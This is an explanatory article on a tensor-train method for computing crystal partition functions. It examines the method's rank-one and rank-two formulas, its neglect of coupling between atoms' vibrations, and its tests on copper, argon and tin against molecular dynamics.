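The last factor is the matrix row through the pivot. It contains every arrangement in which the first coordinate is at its centre, so it is a tensor with one index fewer, and its largest entry is again F₀. Applying the same cross to the second coordinate gives

F(j, i₂, i₃, …, i_3N) ≈ f₂(i₂) × (1/F₀) × F(j, j, i₃, …, i_3N)

After 3N − 1 such steps, only F(j, …, j, i_3N) is left. This is the last fibre, so it needs no further approximation. The result is a product of 3N fibres with 3N − 1 divisions by F₀:

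F(i₁, …, i_3N) ≈ f₁(i₁) f₂(i₂) ⋯ f_3N(i_3N) / F₀^(3N−1)

The integration rule for tensor trains then replaces each fibre by its weighted sum:

Z ≈ F₀^(1−3N) × [Σ w(i) f₁(i)] × [Σ w(i) f₂(i)] × ⋯ × [Σ w(i) f_3N(i)]

The formula is easier to read if we divide each fibre by F₀. Let ΔU_k(i) be the energy needed to move coordinate k from its centre to grid point i, and define

s_k = Σ w(i) exp(−ΔU_k(i)/kT)

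Then

Z ≈ exp(−U₀/kT) × s₁ s₂ ⋯ s_3N

Each length s_k measures the width of the energy valley along coordinate k while the rest of the crystal stays still.

This form also makes numerical overflow easy to avoid. With a binding energy of 3.5 eV per atom, typical of copper, F₀ for 256 atoms at 300 K is about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, far too large for double precision. The logarithm, ln Z ≈ −U₀/kT + Σ ln s_k, contains only numbers of ordinary size.

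For the Einstein crystal, ΔU_k is κx²/2 and s_k is √(2πkT/κ), so the formula reproduces the exact Z. A coarse grid is enough, since the trapezoidal rule with 21 evenly spaced points across ten thermal widths gives s_k to within one part in a million.

For a real crystal, the formula is exact at grid points where only one coordinate is displaced from its centre. When several are displaced, it adds the energies of the separate displacements and so neglects how moving one atom changes the forces on its neighbours.

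### From 3N fibres to one

In a perfect crystal of identical atoms, every atom has equivalent surroundings. Moving one atom along x therefore gives the same weighted sum as moving any other atom along x, and likewise for y and z. Three fibres are enough:

Z ≈ exp(−U₀/kT) × (s_x s_y s_z)^N

In face-centred cubic, body-centred cubic and diamond cubic crystals, the three directions are equivalent too. The formula then needs a single one-dimensional sum, s:

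Z ≈ exp(−U₀/kT) × s^(3N)

With 21 grid points per coordinate, the number of energy evaluations for a 256-atom cell falls from about 15,000 to 21.

The diamond structure of α-tin has two kinds of site whose surroundings are mirror images. An atom at one kind of site can have a fibre that runs in the opposite direction to that of an atom at the other, but the two fibres have the same sum if the grid is symmetric about the site. β-tin is tetragonal, so x and y are equivalent but z is different, and two fibres are enough.

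The cubic formula also shows where the free energy and the pressure come from. The configurational part of the free energy per atom is

−(kT/N) ln Z ≈ U₀/N − 3kT ln s

Once the cell is large enough for the range of the potential, neither U₀/N nor s depends on the number of atoms, so a larger cell gives the same answer. The pressure is

P ≈ −dU₀/dV + 3NkT d ln s/dV

As in the Einstein crystal, the second term is the thermal pressure, which is positive if the valleys widen as the crystal expands. A program can compute both terms from the static energy and one fibre at two nearby volumes.

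Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the algorithm as a custom variant of TT-cross that "identifies the important crystal symmetries". In the paper, however, the researchers simplify the formula using symmetries they already know, so the algorithm does not have to discover them.

### A second pivot from shifting the crystal

With periodic boundaries, moving every atom by the same amount leaves the energy unchanged. If all the coordinates use the same grid offsets from their sites, the entry F(i, i, …, i) describes the whole crystal moved by an equal distance along x, y and z, so it equals F₀ for every i. These entries form the super-diagonal of the tensor, which is like the diagonal of a matrix.

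The rank-one formula gets these entries badly wrong because it counts the full energy for every displaced coordinate. Shifting a whole harmonic crystal of 256 atoms by half a thermal width (here, the width for a single atom moving among stationary neighbours) should leave its weight unchanged. The formula instead multiplies the weight by about 2×10⁻⁴².

Truong and colleagues therefore take their second pivot from the super-diagonal. The first pivot is still the crystal on its sites, and the second is the same crystal after a shift of δ in every coordinate. A rank-two cross needs a 2×2 matrix S_k at each of the 3N − 1 links in the train, where k is the number of coordinates to the left of the link:

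| | Coordinates after k unshifted | Coordinates after k shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates 1 to k unshifted | F₀ | a_k |
| Coordinates 1 to k shifted | b_k | F₀ |

The mixed entries a_k and b_k describe a crystal in which one part has moved and the rest has not. The coordinates are listed atom by atom, as x₁, y₁, z₁, x₂ and so on, so every third link falls between two atoms. At such a link, the atoms on one side stay on their sites and those on the other side move by δ along each axis. The distances within each part stay the same, but the bonds between the two parts stretch, shorten or tilt, and their extra energy determines the mixed entry. The other links fall between coordinates of the same atom, so only one or two of its three coordinates shift.

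The determinant of S_k is F₀² − a_k b_k. If the Boltzmann factor is very steep, the mixed entries a_k and b_k are close to zero and the determinant is close to F₀². That is the largest determinant a 2×2 matrix with entries between 0 and F₀ can have, so the two pivots nearly satisfy the maximum-volume rule, again without a search.

### The rank-two cores

A core G_k holds four fibres. In each one, coordinate k runs over its grid points i, and the other coordinates stay at one of the two pivots:

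| Fibre | Coordinates before k | Coordinates after k |
|---|---|---|
| G_k(1, i, 1) | unshifted | unshifted |
| G_k(1, i, 2) | unshifted | shifted |
| G_k(2, i, 1) | shifted | unshifted |
| G_k(2, i, 2) | shifted | shifted |

The first and last cores have two fibres each, because they have neighbours on only one side. The preprint gives the formula for G_k(2, i, 1) twice and omits the one for G_k(2, i, 2), so the last row of the table follows the pattern of the other three. Without this fibre, the train would not reproduce the value F₀ at the shifted pivot.

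With M_k as the inverse of S_k, the train is

F(i₁, …, i_3N) ≈ G₁(i₁) M₁ G₂(i₂) M₂ ⋯ M_3N−1 G_3N(i_3N)

The integration rule then applies as before. For the 256-atom cell with 21 points per coordinate, filling all the cores takes about 61,000 energy evaluations if one doesn't use symmetry. For a rank-r train, one picks r points on the super-diagonal and builds r×r matrices in the same way.

A cross formula for tensors reproduces the entries used to build it if its pivots are nested, which means that the pivot settings at each link extend those at the link before. Dolgov and Savostyanov point out that it may not reproduce them otherwise. The pivots here are nested because they all come from cutting the same two arrangements at different places, so the rank-two train reproduces all its fibres exactly, including those through partly shifted crystals.

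The second pivot improves the energy and pressure only if the mixed entries matter. If those entries and the fibres through partly shifted crystals were exactly zero, the train would be the sum of two rank-one products, one centred on the original crystal and the other on the shifted crystal. Z would then double, apart from small losses at the edge of the grid. This would add ln 2 to ln Z at every temperature and volume, so the derivatives that give the energy and pressure would not change. Rank two did improve the results for argon, so the partly shifted arrangements cannot have been negligible there.

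The size of the mixed entries depends on δ and on the link. At the first link, only one coordinate of one atom moves relative to the rest. In a harmonic crystal, the mixed entries there are 0.88F₀ and the determinant is 0.22F₀² when δ is half a thermal width. When δ is two thermal widths, they are 0.14F₀ and 0.98F₀². A small shift therefore makes the two pivots nearly redundant, and a large one leaves little information in the mixed entries. The preprint gives no rule for choosing δ.

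Truong and colleagues also use symmetry to simplify the rank-two formula. They state that in a cubic crystal of identical atoms, all the matrices M_k are identical, as are all the cores except the first and last. The integral then requires only repeated multiplication by one 2×2 matrix. By the definitions above, however, this is strictly true only if the mixed entries vanish. In a harmonic cubic crystal, moving one atom by δ along all three axes takes three times as much energy as moving it along one. If δ is one thermal width, the mixed entries are therefore 0.61F₀ at the first link and 0.22F₀ at the third. Using the same core everywhere is a further approximation, and it is least justified when the mixed entries are large enough for rank two to make a difference.

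### What the method assumes

Both formulas assume that the energy has one dominant minimum, apart from shifts of the whole crystal and exchanges of identical atoms. If atoms can hop between sites, or the crystal can switch between several arrangements of similar energy, a grid around one minimum captures only part of Z. Alexandrov and Petsev's later method also assumes a single well. They remove the three rigid translations from the integral at the start, which changes the pressure only by kT/V, or 1/N of the pressure of an ideal gas with the same number of atoms.

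The steepness assumption is used to choose pivots at rank two. At rank one, the pivot only has to be the highest point, and the grid has to be wide and fine enough to integrate the fibres. The rank-one formula is exact for an Einstein crystal at any temperature, so a broad peak is not a problem in itself.

Assuming identical atoms and a perfect lattice mainly reduces the computation. The general rank-one formula, with a separate s_k for each coordinate, can be written for any solid with a known energy minimum. For example, a 256-site cell with one empty site has 765 coordinates and needs at most 765 fibres, once the remaining atoms have relaxed to their new minimum. This is still a small calculation, but its result may not be accurate. In a crystal with two elements, each element needs its own fibres, and the bonds between the elements may make a product of separate fibres less accurate.

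The user must also supply the crystal structure of every phase to be compared. A phase that nobody has proposed will not appear in the phase diagram, even if its free energy is lower.

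## Does the rank-one formula ignore how atoms move together?

Yes. Each factor in the rank-one formula moves a single coordinate of a single atom while every other coordinate stays at the energy minimum. On a grid fine enough for the weighted sums to equal integrals, the formula is

Z₁ = exp(−U₀/kT) × ∫ exp(−ΔU₁(x)/kT) dx × ⋯ × ∫ exp(−ΔU_3N(x)/kT) dx

The rank-one formula gives the exact configurational integral of a simplified crystal whose energy is U₀ + ΔU₁(q₁) + ⋯ + ΔU_3N(q_3N). In a real crystal, when two neighbours move the same way by the same amount, the bond between them keeps its length, but the formula still adds the energy of stretching it, once for each atom.

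Truong and colleagues do not interpret their formula this way. The worked example and inequality below, which are also not in their paper, come from applying their formula to atoms on ideal springs, where the result can be compared with the exact Z.

### Einstein's crystal and the cell theory

If every ΔU is a parabola, Z₁ is the Z of an Einstein crystal. Einstein (1907), in *Planck's Theory of Radiation and the Theory of Specific Heat*, gave all 3N vibrations of a solid the same frequency and used Planck's radiation formula for their average energy. He had to get that frequency from a measurement, such as the infrared frequency the substance absorbs most strongly. THOR computes each ΔU, which can have any shape, from the interatomic potential, but it treats the motion classically.

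John Lennard-Jones and A. F. Devonshire published a closer relative in 1937, in *Critical phenomena in gases*. In their cell theory, as Magee and Wilding (2001), in *The Lennard-Jones–Devonshire cell model revisited*, set it out, each particle moves independently in its own cell around a lattice site. Apart from a constant factor per particle, the theory gives

Z ≈ exp(−U₀/kT) × v_f^N

The free volume v_f is the integral of exp(−ΔU/kT) over one cell, where ΔU is the energy of moving one particle away from the cell's centre. Replacing v_f with s_x s_y s_z gives THOR's rank-one formula for a crystal of identical atoms.

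To get ΔU, Lennard-Jones and Devonshire used a pair potential and spread each particle's 12 nearest neighbours evenly over a sphere, which made the integral manageable by hand. THOR instead keeps the neighbours on their sites and accepts any potential. The cell theory also had a different aim, which was to describe gases and liquids.

For many years, the main success of the cell theory was its prediction of the critical temperature, above which liquid and gas are no longer distinct. It gave about 1.3 in the usual reduced units, close to the 1.312 from modern simulations. Magee and Wilding recomputed the theory's phase diagram and found that the critical point at about 1.3 belongs to a transition between a solid-like and a liquid-like phase. The theory's liquid–gas critical point is at 2.17, so the agreement was a coincidence. However, Barker (1954) estimated the effect of correlations between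 neighbouring cells and found it negligible for many purposes.

Researchers who study solids at high pressure use a version called the particle-in-cell method. It fixes the neighbours at their lattice sites and integrates over all three coordinates of the moving atom together. Rank one also separates x, y and z. In a cubic crystal whose atoms are joined by springs, this separation makes no difference, because the energy of moving one atom has no terms that mix the three directions. Higher-order terms can mix them. For hexagonal iron, Gannarelli, Alfè and Gillan, in *The particle-in-cell model for ab initio thermodynamics*, include a term proportional to z²(x² + y²). This term is zero whenever the atom moves along a single axis, so it contributes nothing along THOR's fibres.

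### Two coupled springs

Take two coordinates, x and y. A spring of stiffness κ ties each one to its own site, and a spring of stiffness c joins them:

U = ½κ(x² + y²) + ½c(x − y)²

Let κ = c = 1, with k still standing for Boltzmann's constant. If y stays at zero, x feels both its own spring and the joining spring, a total stiffness of 2. The same is true of y with x at zero. Each one-dimensional integral is therefore √(2πkT/2), and the rank-one result is

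Z₁ = 2πkT/2

For the exact answer, consider how x and y move together. If they move the same way, the joining spring does not stretch. The stiffness of this motion is 1. If they move in opposite ways, the joining spring stretches by twice as much as either of them moves, and the stiffness is 3. These two motions are independent, so

Z = 2πkT/√3

The rank-one value of Z is 0.866 times the exact one, so the free energy, −kT ln Z, is too high by 0.144kT. Holding the neighbour still makes the energy rise too steeply with x, so the mean square of x is only ½kT at rank one, compared with ⅔kT in the exact calculation.

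The average potential energy is still exact. Both versions of Z are proportional to T, so both give kT. By equipartition, each independent motion in a classical system of springs has an average potential energy of ½kT, whatever its stiffness.

The thermal pressure depends on how ln Z changes as the volume changes the springs.

| What changes | Derivative of ln Z, exact | Derivative of ln Z, rank one |
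|---|---|---|
| only κ | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| only c | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| both, in the same proportion | −1 | −1 |

The rank-one pressure is exact if compression stiffens both kinds of spring in the same proportion. The thermal pressure is 50 percent too large if compression stiffens only the joining spring, and 25 percent too small if it stiffens only the springs to the sites.

The loss depends on the choice of coordinates. If the variables are x + y and x − y, the Boltzmann factor is a product of two bell curves, so rank one is exact. For a crystal of springs, the equivalent variables are the normal modes, the independent patterns in which the atoms vibrate. THOR's 2025 formulas instead use the x, y and z displacements of individual atoms.

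### From two springs to a crystal

For a crystal of springs, the stiffnesses form a matrix H of second derivatives of the energy. The diagonal entry H_kk is the stiffness along coordinate k when all other coordinates are held fixed, and the off-diagonal entries describe the coupling between coordinates. In the example, the diagonal entries are 2 and the off-diagonal entries are −1.

Because sliding the whole crystal takes no energy, the determinant of H is zero. Fixing one atom removes the three sliding motions and leaves d = 3N − 3 coordinates. Then

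Z = exp(−U₀/kT) (2πkT)^(d/2) / √(det H)

Z₁ = exp(−U₀/kT) (2πkT)^(d/2) / √(H₁₁ H₂₂ ⋯ H_dd)

Hadamard's inequality states that the determinant of such a matrix is never larger than the product of its diagonal entries, and that the two are equal only when every off-diagonal entry is zero. Rank one can therefore only underestimate Z in a stable harmonic crystal. The error in the free energy is

F₁ − F = (kT/2) ln(H₁₁ H₂₂ ⋯ H_dd / det H)

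The error is proportional to T, so it is entirely in the entropy, which comes out too low. The energy is exact no matter how strong the coupling is.

In a cubic crystal of identical atoms, every diagonal entry equals the average stiffness of the normal modes. The determinant is the product of those stiffnesses, so the rank-one formula replaces their geometric mean with their arithmetic mean. The Debye model gives a rough estimate of the resulting error. It assumes that the number of vibrations in each small frequency interval grows as the square of the frequency, up to a cutoff. Under this assumption, the rank-one free energy is too high by 0.234kT per atom, or about 6 meV at 300 K. For 256 atoms, this makes Z too small by a factor of about 10²⁶.

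Alexandrov and Petsev prove a related result for nickel–aluminium. They divide H into a nickel block, an aluminium block, and a block that couples them. Treating the two elements separately gives the harmonic energy exactly but misses part of the free energy and pressure. In a 128-atom cell at 100 K, the missing free energy is −2.88 meV per atom, about a third of kT, and the missing pressure is 0.095 GPa, about 14 percent of the pressure from molecular dynamics.

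The coupling is this strong because all eight nearest neighbours of every atom belong to the other element, so the stiffest bonds are in the coupling block. The rank-one formula drops this block and also the coupling within each element. By Hadamard's inequality, this makes its harmonic free energy too high by at least 2.88 meV per atom. The pressure has no such inequality, and its errors can cancel. The rank-one error of 6 to 7 percent in this alloy is smaller than 14 percent, presumably because dropping the coupling within each element causes an error of the opposite sign.

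Hadamard's inequality covers only the harmonic part of the energy. A real crystal also has anharmonic coupling, such as a term proportional to x²y², where x and y are the displacements of two different atoms. Leaving out a positive term of this kind lowers the calculated free energy, so the total error could have either sign.

### Lenient and demanding tests

Comparing the energy at a fixed volume is a weak test, because an Einstein crystal with springs of any stiffness has the energy U₀ + 3NkT, and U₀ comes directly from the potential. Only the departure from 3NkT, which comes from anharmonic motion, tests the integration. In their later paper, Alexandrov and Petsev also write that equipartition sets the energy and that coupling between modes hardly affects it.

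The pressure is harder to get right, though less so when its static part, −dU₀/dV, is large, because that part also comes directly from the potential. The thermal part is correct if compression multiplies all the stiffnesses by about the same factor, as in the last row of the table.

Gannarelli and colleagues found that iron at the pressures of the Earth's core behaves in this way. They compared the particle-in-cell method with a calculation that includes all the coupled vibrations, using the same quantum-mechanical energies for both. The particle-in-cell error in the logarithm of the mean frequency was nearly the same at every volume, so it almost disappeared from the volume derivative. The two methods gave similar thermal pressures at 2000, 4000 and 6000 K, and the calculated pressure–volume curve for shock-compressed iron matched experiment almost exactly.

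The particle-in-cell method got the sign of the anharmonic free energy wrong. At 7 Å³ per atom and 6000 K, it gave about +15 meV per atom, whereas the full calculation gave a negative value. The error mattered little because the anharmonic part was small, but it shows that an accurate integral over one atom's valley may not capture anharmonicity correctly.

Copper also suits independent-atom methods, at least as a perfect crystal. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the free-energy-minimization method* (1995) used three copper potentials to test a method that decouples the atoms' vibrations. The method's lattice parameters and free energies agreed well with those from thermodynamic integration. The errors were larger for surfaces and vacancies, partly because of the decoupling, according to the study. According to Isoardi, Allan and Barrera (2004), the harmonic version of this approach, the local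 harmonic model, neglects every term coupling the vibrations of different atoms.

Of the tests in the 2025 paper, the phase boundary of tin is the most sensitive to missing coupling, because it depends on the free-energy difference between two crystal structures. An error of 0.234kT per atom would cancel if both structures had it. But the error depends on the spread of the normal-mode stiffnesses, which can differ between structures whose atoms have different arrangements of neighbours. If the structures' entropies differed by 0.5k per atom and their rank-one errors by 0.05kT, the transition temperature would move by about 10 percent.

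### A cheap method that keeps the coupling

The quasi-harmonic approximation makes the opposite choice to rank one, keeping the coupling and leaving out the anharmonic motion. A calculation goes as follows:

1. Move one atom slightly off its site and compute the forces on all the atoms. Dividing the forces by the displacement gives one column of H. In a cubic crystal of one element, symmetry provides the rest.
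2. Find the normal modes and their frequencies ω.
3. Add up the free energy, F = U₀ + kT Σ ln(ħω/kT), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
4. Repeat at other volumes. The frequencies change with volume, and the slope of F gives the pressure.

For the two coupled springs, this gives the exact Z. Replacing the sum in step 3 with its quantum version also corrects the classical heat capacity at low temperatures.

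For a perfect crystal, the quasi-harmonic method takes no more computation than the rank-one formula. THOR's 21-point fibre for a cubic crystal requires the energy at 20 displaced positions of an atom. The quasi-harmonic method needs the forces at one or two such positions, and molecular-dynamics programs compute forces anyway. The method must then find the eigenvalues of a matrix, which is 768×768 for 256 atoms and takes an ordinary computer about a second. Gannarelli and colleagues likewise note that the particle-in-cell method uses the same displaced-atom calculations as a full vibrational calculation, but keeps only the energies and discards the forces on the other atoms. They suggest using those forces to compute all the vibrations instead.

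Truong and colleagues compare THOR only with molecular dynamics and with thermodynamic integration based on it. Both include anharmonicity and coupling, so they are the right standard for accuracy, but a quasi-harmonic calculation takes much less computing time for crystals like these and would be a better standard for speed. Running one with the same potentials would also show whether THOR is more accurate than another method that needs no sampling. In the 1995 study of copper, thermodynamic integration was the most accurate of the three methods, followed by the quasi-harmonic model and then the method with decoupled atoms.

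### Restoring the coupling with a higher rank

In the tensor-train approach, raising the rank corrects for missing coupling. Alexandrov and Petsev describe the rank as a measure of how strongly the variables are coupled.

In the two-spring example, even rank two can remove most of the error, but how much it removes depends on the pivots. With one pivot at the minimum and the other at x = y = δ, the best δ is about 2.2 thermal widths, which reduces the error in the free energy from 0.144kT to 0.079kT. A thermal width here is √(kT/2), the spread of x when y stays at zero. With the pivots one thermal width on either side of the minimum, the error falls to 0.014kT. In a periodic crystal, moving both pivots by the same amount has no effect except at the edges of the grid, so only the distance between them matters.

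A rank-two train can also correct errors that build up over a large crystal. It multiplies 2×2 matrices along its whole length, so a modest correction at each link can compound into a large change in Z, whereas a sum of two products would be unlikely to make up a factor of 10²⁶. But two pivots may not contain the right information for this, because they involve only rigid shifts of all or part of the crystal, while the normal modes include many other patterns of motion. Alexandrov and Petsev later found that raising the rank gave erratic pressures in an alloy.

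Truong and colleagues needed rank two only for argon. They connect this with argon's neural-network potential, which is not a sum of pair terms, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Even a pair term can make rank one inexact, as the spring between x and y does. And the potentials for copper and tin, like argon's, are not sums of pair terms, yet the researchers judged rank one sufficient for both.

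## How closely did THOR match simulations of copper and argon?

For copper, THOR at rank one gave nearly the same energies and pressures as molecular dynamics. For argon, rank one was less accurate, and Truong and colleagues needed rank two to match the simulations. They show both comparisons as graphs, without a table of differences or a percentage error, so readers can only estimate the remaining errors by eye.

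### The crystals and the reference runs

Both elements form face-centred cubic crystals. Truong and colleagues fixed the density at three values for each and computed the internal energy and pressure at a series of temperatures. The densities determine how far apart the atoms are:

| Crystal | Density (g/cm³) | Lattice constant (Å) | Nearest neighbours (Å) | Relative to ordinary density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
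| Copper | 8.94 | 3.61 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Copper | 9.21 | 3.58 | 2.53 | 1.03 |
| Copper | 9.49 | 3.54 | 2.51 | 1.06 |
| Argon | 3.23 | 4.35 | 3.07 | 1.77 |
| Argon | 3.35 | 4.29 | 3.04 | 1.84 |
| Argon | 3.48 | 4.24 | 3.00 | 1.91 |

The two compressed copper crystals are 1 and 2 percent shorter along each side than the ordinary one. Copper has a bulk modulus of about 140 GPa, so compressing it this much takes pressures of roughly 5 and 10 GPa.

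Argon is far softer than copper, but the test compresses it much more. A parameter file in the KIM API, a software interface for interatomic potentials, gives ordinary solid argon a lattice constant of 5.26 Å, which corresponds to a density of 1.82 g/cm³. The test densities are nearly twice that, and a standard equation of state for compressed solids puts the pressure at very roughly 13 to 20 GPa. The published paper's abstract specifies "high (GPa) pressures" for both elements, a detail Truong and colleagues added after the preprint.

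The reference simulations used 256 atoms (4×4×4 unit cells of four atoms each) at fixed volume and temperature. Each run had 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds, or 4 picoseconds in total. A copper atom vibrates about five times per picosecond, so a run covers about 20 vibrations. Truong and colleagues mention an equilibration period for tin but not for these runs.

Runs this short leave some noise in the averages. In a harmonic crystal of 256 atoms, the potential energy per atom fluctuates by about 0.08kT, or 2 meV at 300 K. If each vibration period counts as one independent sample, the average is uncertain by about 0.4 meV per atom, roughly 1 percent of the thermal part of the potential energy. Cell size also has a small effect. With the total momentum fixed at zero, a 256-atom crystal has 765 vibrational modes, whereas the rank-one formula includes 768, a difference of 0.4 percent.

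### Copper

The copper potential is called SMATB, for "second-moment approximation to tight binding". In the form set out in LAMMPS's *pair_style smatb command*, a page of the simulation program's manual, the energy of atom i is

E_i = Σ α(r_ij) − √(Σ Ξ²(r_ij))

Both sums run over the neighbours j within a cutoff distance. The first term is a repulsion between pairs of atoms. The second is the drop in energy when the metal's electrons spread over neighbouring atoms, and Ξ measures how easily they move between atoms. Both α and Ξ fall off exponentially with distance, and the program brings them smoothly to zero at the cutoff.

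Truong and colleagues report "excellent agreement with MD results" for energy and pressure at all three densities, with both rank one and rank two. The thermal part of the pressure is the most important comparison because energy is a lenient test.

Copper's thermal pressure is about 2 GPa at room temperature, so a 10 percent error in THOR's value would change the total pressure by 0.2 GPa. That would be hard to see on a graph showing all three densities, because the curves for neighbouring densities are about 5 GPa apart. The curve at 8.94 g/cm³ is the most useful because a potential fitted to copper's ordinary lattice constant has almost no static pressure there, so nearly all the pressure is thermal.

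Good agreement is also physically plausible. In copper, bonds between nearest neighbours provide most of the stiffness, so compression should stiffen all the vibrations by nearly the same factor. The rank-one thermal pressure should then be nearly right.

### A neural network for argon

For argon, Truong and colleagues trained a Hierarchically Interacting Particle Neural Network (HIP-NN), which describes each atom's surroundings with a list of numbers called features. Interaction layers update an atom's features using those of its neighbours, with weights that depend on distance. Atomic layers then process each atom's features separately. The argon model has 60 features per atom, two interaction layers, three atomic layers and a cutoff of 5.5 Å. Each interaction layer carries information up to 5.5 Å, so atoms up to 11 Å apart can affect each other's energy.

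The network is called "hierarchical" because it adds up the energy in levels, with one contribution for each atom before any interaction layer and another after each layer. The later contributions should be smaller corrections. *Hierarchical modeling of molecular energies using a deep neural network* (2017) introduced the design and tested it on molecules. In its best models, the error fell exponentially as more levels were included. Predictions were less reliable when the later contributions were not small, so large ones can serve as a warning.

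The training data came from 425 calculations with MP2, a quantum-chemical method that includes the van der Waals attraction between argon atoms. MP2 leaves out the three-atom part of this attraction, which appears only at the next order of the theory. Truong and colleagues chose the structures by active learning, in which the model helps to find the examples it needs:

1. Train eight networks on the existing MP2 data.
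2. Use them to simulate a cluster of up to 40 argon atoms, held together by a weak inward force beyond a radius of 7 Å.
3. Stop when the networks disagree, meaning that the standard deviation of their force predictions exceeds 0.25 eV/Å.
4. Compute that arrangement with MP2, add it to the data and train again.

After 20 generations, they trained the final model on 340 structures, 80 percent of the total. They split the rest evenly between validation and testing.

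These clusters were probably much less dense than the crystals in the THOR test. Forty atoms in a sphere of radius 7 Å have about 36 Å³ each, the same as in ordinary solid argon, while the test crystals have 19 to 21 Å³ per atom. The confining force was 0.01 eV/Å per atom, which would produce a pressure of only about 0.1 GPa even if it acted on all 40 atoms at once. Atoms could still have come as close as 3 Å in hot collisions or in the starting arrangements, but in the test crystals every atom has 12 neighbours at about that distance, so the network may have been extrapolating. The comparison with MD is still fair because MD used the same network, but the results are weaker evidence about real argon.

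### Where rank one fell short

Truong and colleagues found that rank two "consistently improves the approximation" for both the energy and pressure of argon. The improvement in pressure could come from ordinary coupling between vibrations. At 300 K, thermal pressure is probably no more than a tenth of the total at these densities, so a 2 percent error in the total would mean an error of at least 20 percent in the thermal part.

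The improvement in energy is more surprising because harmonic coupling causes no error in the rank-one energy. If the rank-one energy for argon was wrong, the cause must be anharmonic motion or a numerical problem, such as noise in the reference run or a poor grid.

The rank-two energy also depends on δ, the shift between the two pivots. If δ stays fixed while the temperature changes, the ratio of δ to the thermal width changes, and so does the correction to ln Z. Rank two can therefore add error to an energy that was already exact in a harmonic crystal. Rank two evidently helped for argon, but Truong and colleagues do not show how much the result depends on δ.

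### Is the pair approximation the reason?

Truong and colleagues say they used the argon model mainly to show that a potential requires higher-order tensor integration when it is not a sum over pairs of atoms.

The copper potential is a counterexample because it contains a square root, yet rank one was enough for it. If an atom has 12 neighbours at the same distance, the first on its own would contribute a bonding energy of Ξ, but adding the twelfth to the other 11 contributes only (√12 − √11)Ξ, or about 0.15Ξ. The strength of a bond therefore depends on how many other neighbours the atom has, which a sum over pairs cannot reproduce. The LAMMPS manual attributes the many-body nature of embedded-atom potentials to a similar term.

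There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the explanation. For small displacements q, any smooth potential has the form

U ≈ U₀ + ½ Σ H_kl q_k q_l

Each term contains at most two coordinates, even if the full potential is not a sum over pairs. Many-body forces change the values of H, but terms involving three atoms first appear at third order. Pair potentials also have third- and fourth-order terms, so anharmonicity does not distinguish them from many-body potentials.

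Atoms in compressed argon and copper should move similar distances from their sites at the same temperature, because the two crystals seem to be about equally stiff. Using the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple pair formula, as a rough stand-in, the stiffness felt by one argon atom at 3.35 g/cm³ is about 8 eV/Å². For ordinary copper, it is about 7 eV/Å².

The two experiments differ in the element, the type of potential and the degree of compression, so they cannot isolate the cause. Running THOR on argon with a pair potential at the same densities would directly test the role of the potential. If rank one then matched MD, the cause would be the neural network potential, through either its many-body terms or irregularities outside its training data. If rank one still failed, the cause would be something else.

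Many-body forces are still important in real argon under pressure. If argon atoms interacted only in pairs, the crystal's elastic constants at pressure P would satisfy the Cauchy relation, c₁₂ = c₄₄ + 2P. Measurements show a deviation that grows with pressure, and *First Principles Calculation of Elastic Properties of Solid Argon at High Pressures* reproduces it with quantum-mechanical calculations. Even adding three- and four-atom terms to a pair potential may not be enough, because *Pressure-Dependent hcp-to-fcc Phase Transition Path Derived from Exact Lattice Summations* (2026) finds signs that such an expansion converges slowly in compressed argon. So Truong and colleagues had good reason to use a many-body potential, even if it does not explain the rank.

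### Larger simulations and measured pressures

In its press release, Los Alamos National Laboratory says that THOR computes the integral "without loss of accuracy" and matches the laboratory's best simulations. The copper and argon tests are too limited to support that claim, because the reference runs were small and short and the paper gives no statistical uncertainties for them. In their 2026 work on alloys, Alexandrov and Petsev used simulations of 65,536 atoms and decided beforehand how much disagreement they would accept, such as 0.5 meV per atom in the energy. A similar comparison for copper and argon would show how accurate ranks one and two are.

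An earlier paper, *Solution to the key problem of statistical physics* (2019), compared calculated pressures for solid argon with experiment. Its direct integral approach moves one atom along an axis while the others stay on their sites, which for a cubic crystal amounts to the same formula as THOR's rank one. The pressures, calculated for 32,000 atoms with a Lennard-Jones potential, were mostly within 5 percent of measured values. The largest difference was 6.63 percent, at 80 K, where the measurements are uncertain by 50 bar or more. This suggests that rank one can work reasonably well for argon with a pair potential, but those crystals were close to the ordinary density, at 35.5 to 38.8 Å³ per atom. Errors in the potential and in the formula could also have partly cancelled each other.

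Measurements also exist for the compressed crystals. Dewaele, Rosa and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and equation of state of face-centered cubic and hexagonal close packed*, compressed argon to 20 GPa at 10 to 296 K, and to 114 GPa at 296 K. *Toroidal diamond anvil cell for detailed measurements under extreme static pressures* extends the pressure–volume curve to 248 GPa. Comparing THOR's results with these data would mainly test the neural network.

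Argon could also provide a harder test of the integration. Dewaele and colleagues saw part of their face-centred cubic argon change to a hexagonal close-packed structure, starting between 4.2 and 13 GPa depending on the sample. The toroidal-cell experiment showed no sign of that structure up to 429 GPa. Both structures give each atom 12 nearest neighbours and differ only in how the layers stack, so their free energies are very close. According to *A simple environment-dependent overlap potential and Cauchy violation in solid argon*, pair models without quantum zero-point motion all favour the hexagonal structure, while a three-atom exchange energy helps to stabilise the cubic one. Truong and colleagues tested only the cubic structure. Computing the free-energy difference between the two structures with both THOR and thermodynamic integration, using the same potential, would reveal errors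 too small to see in a pressure curve.

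## Where does the figure of 400 times faster come from?

The figure comes from a single calculation, the boundary between two crystal forms of tin. Truong and colleagues report that THOR needed about 5 core hours (one core hour is one processor core working for one hour) to trace it, while the reference simulations needed 2,560. The ratio is 512, and it would still exceed 400 if THOR had needed 6.3 core hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory says "more than 400 times faster" in its press release and applies this to copper and argon as well, although the paper gives computing times only for tin.

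### Why tin changes form

At ordinary pressure, the stable form of tin below 286 K (13 °C) is α-tin, a grey semiconductor with a diamond-cubic structure. Above that temperature, it is β-tin, a white metal with a tetragonal structure. If β-tin stays cold long enough, it can turn into α-tin and expand by 25 to 30 percent, which makes tin objects crumble.

The stable form is the one with the lower Gibbs free energy per atom, G = E + PV − TS, where S is the entropy. α-tin has the lower energy, so it is stable at low temperatures. β-tin has softer vibrations and therefore more entropy, so its G falls faster as the temperature rises. Both forms can coexist where the two curves cross, because converting an atom from one form to the other leaves the total G unchanged there. β-tin takes up less volume, so raising the pressure favours it and lowers the crossing temperature.

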